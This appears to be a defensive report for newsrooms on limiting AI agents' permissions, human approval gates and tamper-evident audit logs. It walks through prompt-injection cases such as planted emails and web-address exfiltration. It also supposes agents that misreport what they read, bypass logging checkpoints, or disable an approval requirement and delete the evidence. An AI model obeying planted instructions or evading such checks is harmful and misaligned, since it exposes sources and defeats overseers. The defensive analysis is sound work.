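1. It collects the current rules for that tool and puts the ones that forbid calls first.
2. It inserts the call's actual values into each rule's conditions.
3. It follows the first rule whose conditions are true.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The same call under the same rules always gets the same answer, but the rules can change during a task. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain to-do email requires.

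At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of the user's recent messages, to be posted to the user's Slack account. The model that writes the rules proposes to allow reading recent email, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages. These additions would expand what the agent can do, so they need approval. The agent then learns that the Slack name is "alice", and the model restricts Slack messages to that recipient. This change only narrows what the agent can do, so it takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent still posts the summary the user wanted.

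The planted text might also mislead the model that writes the rules, which is why Progent checks every change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ count as a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. Any other change is an expansion. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, compares the two sets for all possible arguments, not just the ones the agent has tried. Between approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow.

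An organisation can set permanent rules that override the ones the model writes. For example, a newspaper could forbid all access to its source files, whatever the task.

### How well Progent worked

When GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the rules, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark that covers ten types of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

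Both results come from tests that automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. They show that GPT-4o wrote good rules for most tasks and that the fixed check enforced those rules. On AgentDojo, the rules written at the start of the task cut successful attacks to 2.5% even without later changes. No attack succeeded when a security-minded person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so there was little to review, though a busy newsroom may be less careful.

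It is less clear how much work Progent prevents. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Betser and colleagues, who were presenting a rival system, compared published results and report a clear fall in the tasks completed. They acknowledge that differences between the tests make their comparison approximate. Neither paper shows how Progent would affect newsroom work.

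Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent prefer one hotel over another, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within permitted actions. A newsroom can't ignore that problem, since a press release could persuade an agent to favour one company's figures in a summary without triggering a forbidden call.

### MiniScope, AgenTRIM and elastic least privilege

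*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds its rules from the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, rather than asking a model to write them. It first works out which scopes include others. When an agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the least permissive set of scopes that covers it, then prompts the user to approve any new ones, either once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's login details and attaches them only to permitted calls, so the agent never holds them.

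Calculating which scopes an agent needs is useful because scope names can mislead. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events permits more kinds of request than the one for reading events in general. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to pick the scopes instead, the best commercial models matched MiniScope's selection 70–83% of the time, and open models only 20–34%. But MiniScope by default scores a scope by how many kinds of request it permits, so a scope for five harmless lookups could score worse than one for a single deletion unless the organisation changes the measure.

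MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted. For example, Slack's usual permission for sending messages lets an agent write to anybody in the organisation. Progent could restrict the agent to one recipient, but somebody or something would have to write that rule.

AgenTRIM, developed by Betser and colleagues, divides tools into low-risk ones that read and high-risk ones that change something. If the agent proposes only reading, it gets all the reading tools. If it proposes only changes, it gets just the tools it named, and a second model judges each call against a short summary of the task so far. If it proposes both, the reading comes first. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, probably because the running summary kept the agent from repeating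 the same call. Because the judge is a language model, AgenTRIM can't offer the certainty of a fixed rule.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege but have not yet tested it. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily borrow more, up to a maximum its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget, and the agent can see how much of it each option would use when it plans, so it has a reason to choose the less powerful one.

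The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate with outsiders or change something. Parkinson and colleagues multiply the price by

1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already acquired. The tips assistant would have a multiplier of 1.5 after it read a stranger's message and 3 after it also opened the shared drive. The system would then refuse permission to send email at any price. Giving up access to the drive wouldn't lower the multiplier, because the assistant might remember what it read there. It would have to start a new session with an empty memory.

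This rule would have protected the nurse even if no one had foreseen the care-home company's attack. But it relies on correct labels. If an administrator hadn't marked the shared drive as sensitive, the assistant could have kept its permission to send email.

### The tips inbox, before and after

The invented newspaper can look at what the duty editor wants from each of its assistant's permissions and find a narrower way to provide it. This is better than removing one of the permissions.

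| Job | Before | After | What enforces the limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the overnight tips | The whole mailbox | Messages since the last summary | A tool that the newspaper runs; the agent never holds the mailbox login | A hostile message distorts the summary |
| Check whether a colleague is on the story | Search of the whole shared drive | Search of a list of story subjects and the desks responsible | The agent's account has no rights on the drive | The list shows what the newspaper is working on |
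| Thank the senders | Any message to any address | Nothing; the mail system sends a fixed reply | The agent has no tool or credential for sending | The reply reaches an account that the sender's employer monitors |
| Deliver the summary | Formatted text with links and images | Plain text in one document | The agent can write only to that document, and software removes links and images | The editor pastes it somewhere less private |
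| Anything else | Whatever the credentials happen to allow | Nothing | No other tools, and a network rule that blocks outside connections | Someone adds a tool later without reviewing the combination |

Suppose the care-home company sends the same message again. The model mistakes the planted text for part of its job and looks up the care-home story. The list shows that the investigations desk is working on it but doesn't include the nurse's name, and the assistant can't send even the name of the desk. If a colleague later restores its ability to send email, the company might learn that an investigation exists, but not who spoke to the newspaper.

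The duty editor can no longer see a reporter's notes and has to call the investigations desk instead. Somebody also has to keep the list of subjects up to date. The reply to senders is less personal, and the newspaper may drop it altogether to protect confidential sources.

The new permissions don't prevent a distorted summary. The tool that fetches the messages can partly remedy this by printing their number at the top. If fourteen tips arrived and the summary covers thirteen, the editor can look for the missing one. The count won't help the editor spot a tip that the assistant mentioned but misdescribed.

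### When "read-only" is not enough

Even when read-only access works perfectly, it stops an agent from changing records but doesn't keep them secret. The agent may still be able to read every file about a source, and its answer can reveal what it finds to someone who couldn't have opened those files.

Reading can also transmit information directly. An agent fetches a web page by sending the page's address to the site that hosts it, and the address can contain other text. An attacker could plant an instruction to add a name from a confidential note to the end of a web address and open the page. An agent that followed the instruction would send the name to the site's owner, even though it only read a page.

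In Betser and colleagues' tests, the attack that most often got past AgenTRIM told the agent to visit a particular website with a reading tool, which AgenTRIM treated as low-risk. It succeeded in about half of the 21 Slack tasks where it appeared, while only three to five of the other 606 attacks worked in a typical run. The attack didn't try to steal anything, but a similar visit could have sent a secret to the website. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may need to class some reading tools as high-risk. A newsroom should do so for any tool that opens web addresses the model supplies, and for any tool that reads source material.

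Some systems also change data when asked to retrieve it. By convention, web requests that fetch a page shouldn't change anything, but developers can ignore this. Opening a link in an email may confirm a subscription or cancel an account. A database query that begins with SELECT can call a stored function that alters records, if the account has permission to run it. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent wrote files to the server through a page meant for retrieving statistics.

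An agent's credential may allow more than the product's description suggests. In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's connections to Gmail and Google Calendar offered only read features but requested permission to modify and delete messages and events. The Gmail connection asked for access to 50 kinds of request, though its features needed only 32. They found six connections with excess access across ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed them since, so an administrator should check the permissions on the current consent screen.

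A newsroom can test whether an agent is read-only by using the agent's credential, without the model, to try to change a dummy file. The service should reject the change. Asking the agent to make the change is a much weaker test, because a model that refuses once might still comply another time. The administrator should also check whether the agent can open outside web addresses and who can see its answers.

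### What the limits cost

Any limit will sometimes block legitimate work. When Betser and colleagues treated every tool as high-risk, agents completed substantially fewer tasks. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but a check that wrongly refuses one legitimate call in five would get the same result about one time in nine. Refusals can also weaken security, because an editor whose agent fails twice before a deadline may ask for a broader credential and never give it back.

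The delay depends on whether a language model makes the decision. MiniScope's calculation added 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting the time the user spent answering requests for permission. For tasks involving several applications, the average was 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. AgenTRIM increased the average time from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds and roughly doubled the cost. Four extra seconds hardly matter for an overnight summary of tips, but they would add about eleven hours to a job that made 10,000 requests one after another.

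In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm between 18% and 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were. Broader scopes would reduce the interruptions but give the agent more room for mistakes.

The upkeep of these limits is harder to measure. A limit can become wrong within months because a supplier adds a tool, a desk moves its files or a reporter changes jobs. A team also has to check that software enforces its written rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite research that found no matching control for 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files people write for agents. A newsroom could write beside each prohibition in its own instructions the name of the system that would block the action. It may have no system to name beside "never contact a source" until someone removes the agent's access to email.

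## Can staff approval catch an agent's bad actions?

Some agents need permission to send letters or change live stories, and a credential that lets an agent send a good letter also lets it send a bad one. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries in 2026 for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, and almost every newsroom she spoke to still saw human oversight as the primary safeguard for AI-generated content.

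Staff approval mostly means editors reading text. An agent also takes actions while producing that text, and an editor who reads only the result may never learn of them.

### Checking an action, a text or a pattern

Requiring staff approval before an agent acts can prevent a deletion, a leak or a premature publication, provided the person recognises the problem from the request. It doesn't help with actions the agent can take without approval. If an agent can search the shared drive freely, an editor may learn of the search only when something from the drive appears in a later request.

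Reviewing a finished text catches visible mistakes, such as a wrong date, a libellous sentence or a quotation that isn't in the cited document, but omissions are hard to spot. An editor could also approve a flawless summary of the council budget without learning that the agent had opened personnel files or overwritten a colleague's notes while writing it.

Many programmers carefully check the code an agent writes but not the actions it asks them to approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for less careful code reviewers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The survey relied on self-reports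 and its sample wasn't representative. Still, editors who check copy carefully may not be as careful when an agent requests access to a folder.

Checking many outputs together can reveal errors that look harmless one at a time. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave Sharma the example of pronouns in translation. A reviewer can't tell whether a system uses male pronouns too often from one text, but can from 10,000. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, argued that newsrooms should check outputs this way as well as reviewing individual items, and that they will need to do so more as AI takes on a larger role.

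The same approach could show that an agent keeps favouring one company's figures, or that it opens the investigations folder during unrelated tasks. It requires a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote. It cannot prevent the first errors, so it is a poor defence against leaks, since a single leak can do the damage.

### What a reviewer has to see

A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. A person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the user allows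 the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

To test what would help, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
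| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe.

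The best display quoted the user's original instruction and took the action, file and recipient from the software's own records, because the agent's description might be wrong. It described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one in a single statement, with a link to the evidence so the reviewer could check it.

An agent might draft a records request to a city council and ask a reporter to approve sending it. A prompt that reads only "Send letter to the records office?" gives the reporter almost nothing to judge. A better prompt would show the reporter's instruction not to reveal what the newspaper already has, the full letter and the address. It would also warn that the second paragraph contains a date found only in the notes of a confidential interview. That warning requires software that tracks which files the agent used. The tracker that Hossain and colleagues built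 flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, so a similar tracker would sometimes fail to warn a reporter about a letter that reveals a source.

Uninformative approval prompts have already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures in user review. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

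### Tired editors and ready-made answers

Reviewing also takes effort that editors may be unable to spare. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, told Sharma that staff now go over AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb", even material they would otherwise be comfortable publishing. This tired them, so Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output they are expected to review. The Reuters Institute article doesn't give the limit or report whether staff caught more errors afterwards.

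Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible AI lead at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried that AI governance was falling on middle managers who were already overloaded. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who has a similar role at Czech Television, pointed out that people can easily skip opening the sources an AI system cites. An approval gate would give the same people more work.

Sharma connects these pressures with "cognitive surrender", the tendency to adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested this tendency in three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had access to a chatbot,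 which they could consult or ignore. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer they followed it 79.8% of the time. They also rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot.

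Shaw and Nave measure the gap between 71.0% and 31.5% with Cohen's *h*, a standard way to compare two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

With *p*₁ = 0.710 and *p*₂ = 0.315, *h* is 0.81. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 51.9% without a timer and 38.9% with one. Both groups followed wrong advice about as often, but people under time pressure were less likely to find the right answer when they rejected that advice.

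The third experiment, with 450 people, had the most encouraging result for newsrooms. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, but still accepted more than half.

Across the three experiments and a small additional online sample, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. Their odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was set to be right than when it was set to be wrong.

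An editor approving an agent's request is in a similar position, because agreeing takes less effort than checking. But the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often reach without help, whereas few editors would be inclined to delete 400 articles. The puzzles also contained all the information needed to solve them, which an approval request may not.

Other differences suggest that approving actions could be harder. Participants chose when to consult the chatbot, while an approval request interrupts an editor's other work. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but a reasonably good agent would rarely make a bad request, so the editor would have little reason to expect one. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild" (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). They are good evidence that people accept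 confident answers too easily, but not a basis for predicting what share of bad requests an editor would approve.

### How often people say yes

Records show that people approve nearly all permission prompts from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

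A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a hundred were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with such a command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

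An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. An editor protecting her own stories would probably catch more than 13.6%, but she might well show the same decline after 50 prompts.

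In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background, who are closer to most newsroom staff. They supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these excessive actions.

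Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. About a third of participants let the assistant read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group could set rules in advance to allow or forbid each kind of action, or to have the assistant ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Some of this group joined later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less secure. Still, the option to forbid actions in advance doesn't help much if people put off the decision until the agent asks.

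People may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly and can't rule out that the agents improved.

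*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of programmers in which 48% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

### When approval is worth having

Approval can still be useful, because people refuse far more often when there is something substantial to judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably about the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more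 carefully than other requests.

Approval is best suited to requests that are rare, specific and hard to undo. An editor can give each request more attention when there are three a week than when there are thirty an hour, and can judge a particular email to a particular recipient better than a general request for permission to send email. If an action is easy to reverse, a later check may be enough and avoids an interruption. Anthropic found that people review routine prompts poorly, but it still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

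Showing staff fewer approval requests isn't enough. Yan also tested an automated filter that cut requests from 18 to 10. Participants who had the filter approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than those who saw every request. Perhaps they assumed that the filter had already removed anything dangerous. The session may also have been too short for 18 requests to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over a full working day.

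How a newsroom reduces approval prompts also affects security. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code prompts when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer. This is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. Telling the agent to stop asking about an action also reduces prompts, but gives it standing permission to take that action.

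An agent can also ask for approval at a few chosen points in a long task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where a check would save more time than it took, by stopping an early mistake from spoiling later steps. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single review at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. BBC Eye's reporters work similarly, directing Haystack stage by stage. The experiment tested how people correct ordinary mistakes, though, and someone who approves one stage can't foresee a planted instruction that the agent will read during the next.

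For the invented newspaper with the tips inbox, approval would have been a poor way to control the thank-you notes. The duty editor would have faced fourteen nearly identical requests each morning, one of which contained the nurse's name. Switching to a fixed reply avoids this. The newspaper could reserve approval for taking down a live story, sending a records request or sharing a file with an outsider, and show the editor exactly what would change or be sent outside the newspaper.

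A news organisation should also test whether staff properly review requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy allows. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also suggests testing reviewers with deliberately flawed requests, which software will block even if a reviewer approves them.

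The newspaper could plant one such request a month and tell the editor the result immediately. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback rejected twice as much bad advice. A memo about the dangers of agents would probably do less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of programmers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any. If editors keep approving the planted requests, the newspaper should set the agent's permissions as if nobody were checking its requests.

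## Who answers for an agent's actions, and what must the record show?

When an editor approves an agent's request, the newsroom can later find out who allowed it. But an agent takes most of its steps without asking anyone. If one of those steps exposes a source or damages a published story, the newsroom has to work out who started the task, what the agent did and who should put it right. To do so, it needs an audit trail that records what the agent read and did, when, and on whose authority.

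### How the requester's name disappears

In the invented newspaper, a freelancer got the production agent to correct her live story, and the CMS recorded the change under the agent's service account. If forty people can give that agent instructions, the log doesn't show which of them requested a change. An editor investigating a malicious change would have to compare the time of the edit with all forty people's chat histories.

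Delegated access causes the opposite problem. The log contains a person's name but doesn't show whether she or her agent opened the file. An investigations editor could face questions about a 3 a.m. search she knows nothing about, and an employee who copied the subscriber list could blame the agent. The same problem arises on outside websites. Digiday's *Publishers and advertisers face new AI agent oversight hurdles* describes 2025 tests of Comet, a browser that can act for its user, made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet identified itself to websites as ordinary Chrome and used the person's home internet address.

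When several agents work together, the decision behind an action may have started with an earlier agent. When the triage agent's summary passed a planted instruction to the research agent, the mail system's log would have shown only the research agent. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on logs of failures in multi-agent systems, in which the best of three methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

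Agents that periodically merge their stored notes may also keep a claim but drop the warnings and limits on its use. An unverified allegation from a builder's rival could become a plain statement that the builder is under investigation. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which claims lost their limits with 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with the authority of its source eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

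### Logs that nobody could join up

A company can log a great deal and still lack an audit trail. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a lender whose agents checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The logs of the agents' tool calls were good enough for developers to find faults, but an auditor who started from one applicant's case couldn't reliably find the tool calls that belonged to it. This was a serious gap because US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

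The team fixed it by making every tool call carry the case number, which meant altering and retesting every existing tool. A newsroom can avoid that work if it decides, before commissioning any tools, that every call must carry a task number.

The lender's agents also kept applying an extra identity check that its compliance staff had dropped for some applicants, because the new policy was still waiting for a reviewer's approval. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. A newsroom agent could likewise keep following last month's legal advice, which is a reason to record the version of the instructions it used.

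### One entry, field by field

Suppose the invented newspaper now requires an editor's approval for changes to live stories, and the freelancer asks for her correction again. An adequate entry might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task and time | Task 8812, step 4; 3 November 2026, 18:42:07 | Groups all the steps that one request set off |
| Requester | Freelance reporter, from her own login; may file drafts only | Supplies the name missing from the CMS log |
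| Agent and model version | Production agent 3.2; model of 14 October; instructions version 27 | Helps explain a sudden change in behaviour |
| Permission used | Service account "production"; right to edit live stories | Reveals that the agent used a right the requester lacks |
| Data read | Story 4417, version 6; court calendar, from an outside website | Allows staff to trace a mistake or planted instruction |
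| Action | Replace "14 March" with "15 March" in paragraph 3 | Gives the exact change |
| Approver | Night editor, 18:41:50; saw both sentences; approval valid once | Identifies who agreed, and to what |
| Result | CMS accepted the edit and created version 7 | Separates attempts from completed actions |
| Link | Hash of step 3: 7be2… | Exposes later tampering |

Marking an approval as valid for one use guards against a fault that Shah and Kathrotia describe, in which an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash repeats an action that was approved only once. The software therefore has to count how often the agent has used each approval and keep that count outside the model's prompt.

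The software around the model should write each entry in the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent also must not be able to change or delete stored entries. Otherwise, an agent that turned off the requirement for a second editor's approval, published a story and restored the requirement could also delete the evidence.

Some failures don't show up in a log of tool calls. When a task runs long, the software may condense the earlier part of the conversation to fit the model's working memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which condensing kept, on average, only 17% of the limits that users had set. If a reporter asked an agent to write a letter without mentioning a confidential interview, that instruction could be lost partway through the task, and the log would contain only the finished letter.

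In the November 2026 paper, Shah and Kathrotia propose making a record whenever information moves: when the agent reads something, writes to its memory or passes work to another agent, and when the software condenses the conversation. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half with deliberate faults. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of the faults. The fuller records detected 98.3%, with no false alarms, and identified the step where each of those faults began. Without the fields that link each piece of information to its origin, the share of faults traced to the right step fell to 48.3%.

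Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so a real newsroom should expect a lower figure. The large drop without the links is still informative, because a developer might easily leave out the "data read" field. Saving storage is not a good reason to omit it, since a thousand records take up about half a megabyte when they contain identifiers instead of whole documents. Agents that work by looking at a screen are the exception, because their screenshots can take up gigabytes.

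### Linking each record to the one before

The last field in the table makes the log tamper-evident. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each record's hash from its own contents and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ ∥ *h*ₙ₋₁)

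Here *r*ₙ is the content of record *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash, *H* is the hash function, and ∥ joins the two pieces of text.

If someone later replaces the night editor's name in step 4, that step's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in step 5. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every step from step 5 to the end of the log. Deleting a record from the middle or reordering records breaks the chain in the same way.

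Anyone who controls the whole log can alter a record and quickly recalculate the hashes that follow it. They can also delete the newest records without breaking the chain. A newspaper can guard against both by sending the latest hash to somebody outside the technical team every night. The Agent Flight Recorder, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia review, can post summary hashes to a public ledger for the same reason. In tests on artificial data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and attempts to keep two versions of the log.

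AEGIS, another system in their review, scans each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and holds high-risk calls until a person approves them. The scan typically adds about eight milliseconds. AEGIS records each decision in a digitally signed, hash-chained log. But it focuses on tool calls and, as Shah and Kathrotia describe it, doesn't record when software condenses a conversation or merges stored notes. It could have held the research agent's email for approval without recording how the triage agent's material had changed along the way.

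An intact chain of records proves that nobody has altered them since the software wrote them, but not that they were true to begin with. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of a simple check on where information came from. The check relied on labels in the text that tools returned, so one planted line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this problem.

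The chain also cannot prove that every action has a record. Guda and colleagues prove that their audit check passes a case if and only if it meets five conditions, including an unbroken sequence of records and no use of tools beyond the agent's role. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the checkpoint that writes the log. If a script contacts a service directly, the check may pass a record as complete when a step is missing. Guda and colleagues identify this as the main way the guarantee fails in practice. In a newsroom, an agent that found a CMS password in a chat message and logged in through a browser might leave only a log entry for opening a web page.

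Guda and colleagues also acknowledge that a record can be complete even when the decision it describes was wrong or a permitted tool was used improperly. If a reporter has the archive agent look up a neighbour's divorce, every field in the log may be filled in correctly, so someone still has to read it and ask why the reporter wanted the information.

### Unused access that the lender's reviewers rejected

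The lender's agents had too much access as well as poor logs. Its identity system handled employees, whose jobs have defined duties, and had no process for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ran on service accounts with far broader permissions than they needed. When the lender reviewed access, it found permissions that no role justified. This was a control failure even though nobody had abused a tool.

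The record should show what an agent could have done as well as what it did, which is a stricter standard than most discussions of agent security apply. If a source asks whether an agent could have read her interview in June, the lack of a log entry for that file is only part of an answer, because a log records only what the agent did. A dated list of every agent's credentials, proving that none of them covered the folder in June, is far more reassuring. The list should also give the reason for each permission, the person who approved it and the date of the last review.

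Guda and colleagues describe their own deployment. Its audit records are confidential, and they don't say how many grants were unjustified. Financial companies also face examiners who can demand such evidence. A newsroom would usually have to assign someone to demand it, preferably not the developer who set up the credentials.

### A log can expose a source

A lender has good reason to keep a full record of every decision, but in a newsroom such a record can expose a source. If the log shows that the investigations editor's agent searched for a nurse by name and then for a care-home company, anyone who reads it can guess who has been talking, even though it contains nothing from the interview.

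Nguyen and colleagues describe the messages that New York Times reporters exchanged with the Epstein Files Engine as confidential. They based their account of typical questions on finished reports and on requests that reporters had posted in a dedicated Slack channel. But the server kept a log, which let them count the journalists and their questions. A record therefore exists, and confidentiality limits who may look at the messages. The Slack channel is a second record of some of the same questions and has its own readers.

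Colleagues who can read the log are the first group to consider. The technician who maintains it may have no right to open the investigations folder, yet full search terms in the log would reveal much of what the folder contains. The newspaper can let the technician see times, tools and error messages, and allow only two or three named people to read the text. The system should also record each time one of them reads it.

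Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and recording fixed identifiers in the log as keyed hashes. An ordinary hash gives a name little protection, because somebody with the care home's staff list could hash every name on it and look for a match. A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation, so the list alone isn't enough to find a match.

The company that runs the model, the maker of the chat program and the service that stores the logs may each hold another copy of the reporter's question. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that cloud services may keep what a newsroom sends them, and that warning applies to all three suppliers. A contract should state how long the supplier keeps questions and answers, which of its staff can read them, and whether it will tell the newspaper about a legal demand in time to contest it.

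Encryption is a weaker defence against a court, which may be able to order whoever holds the key to decrypt the records. A short, fixed retention period protects sources better, because a newspaper can't hand over text it no longer has. The newspaper has to set that period in advance, because destroying records after a demand arrives, or when one is likely, may be unlawful. Legal protection for journalistic material varies between countries, so a newspaper needs its lawyer's advice on whether it covers an agent's logs, including copies held abroad.

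Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, so the newspaper can store the sensitive text separately, put only its keyed hash in the chain and delete the text on schedule. The chain remains valid and still proves that the step took place. But nobody can then recover what the agent read, so an editor who discovers a distorted quotation eight months later may be unable to trace it.

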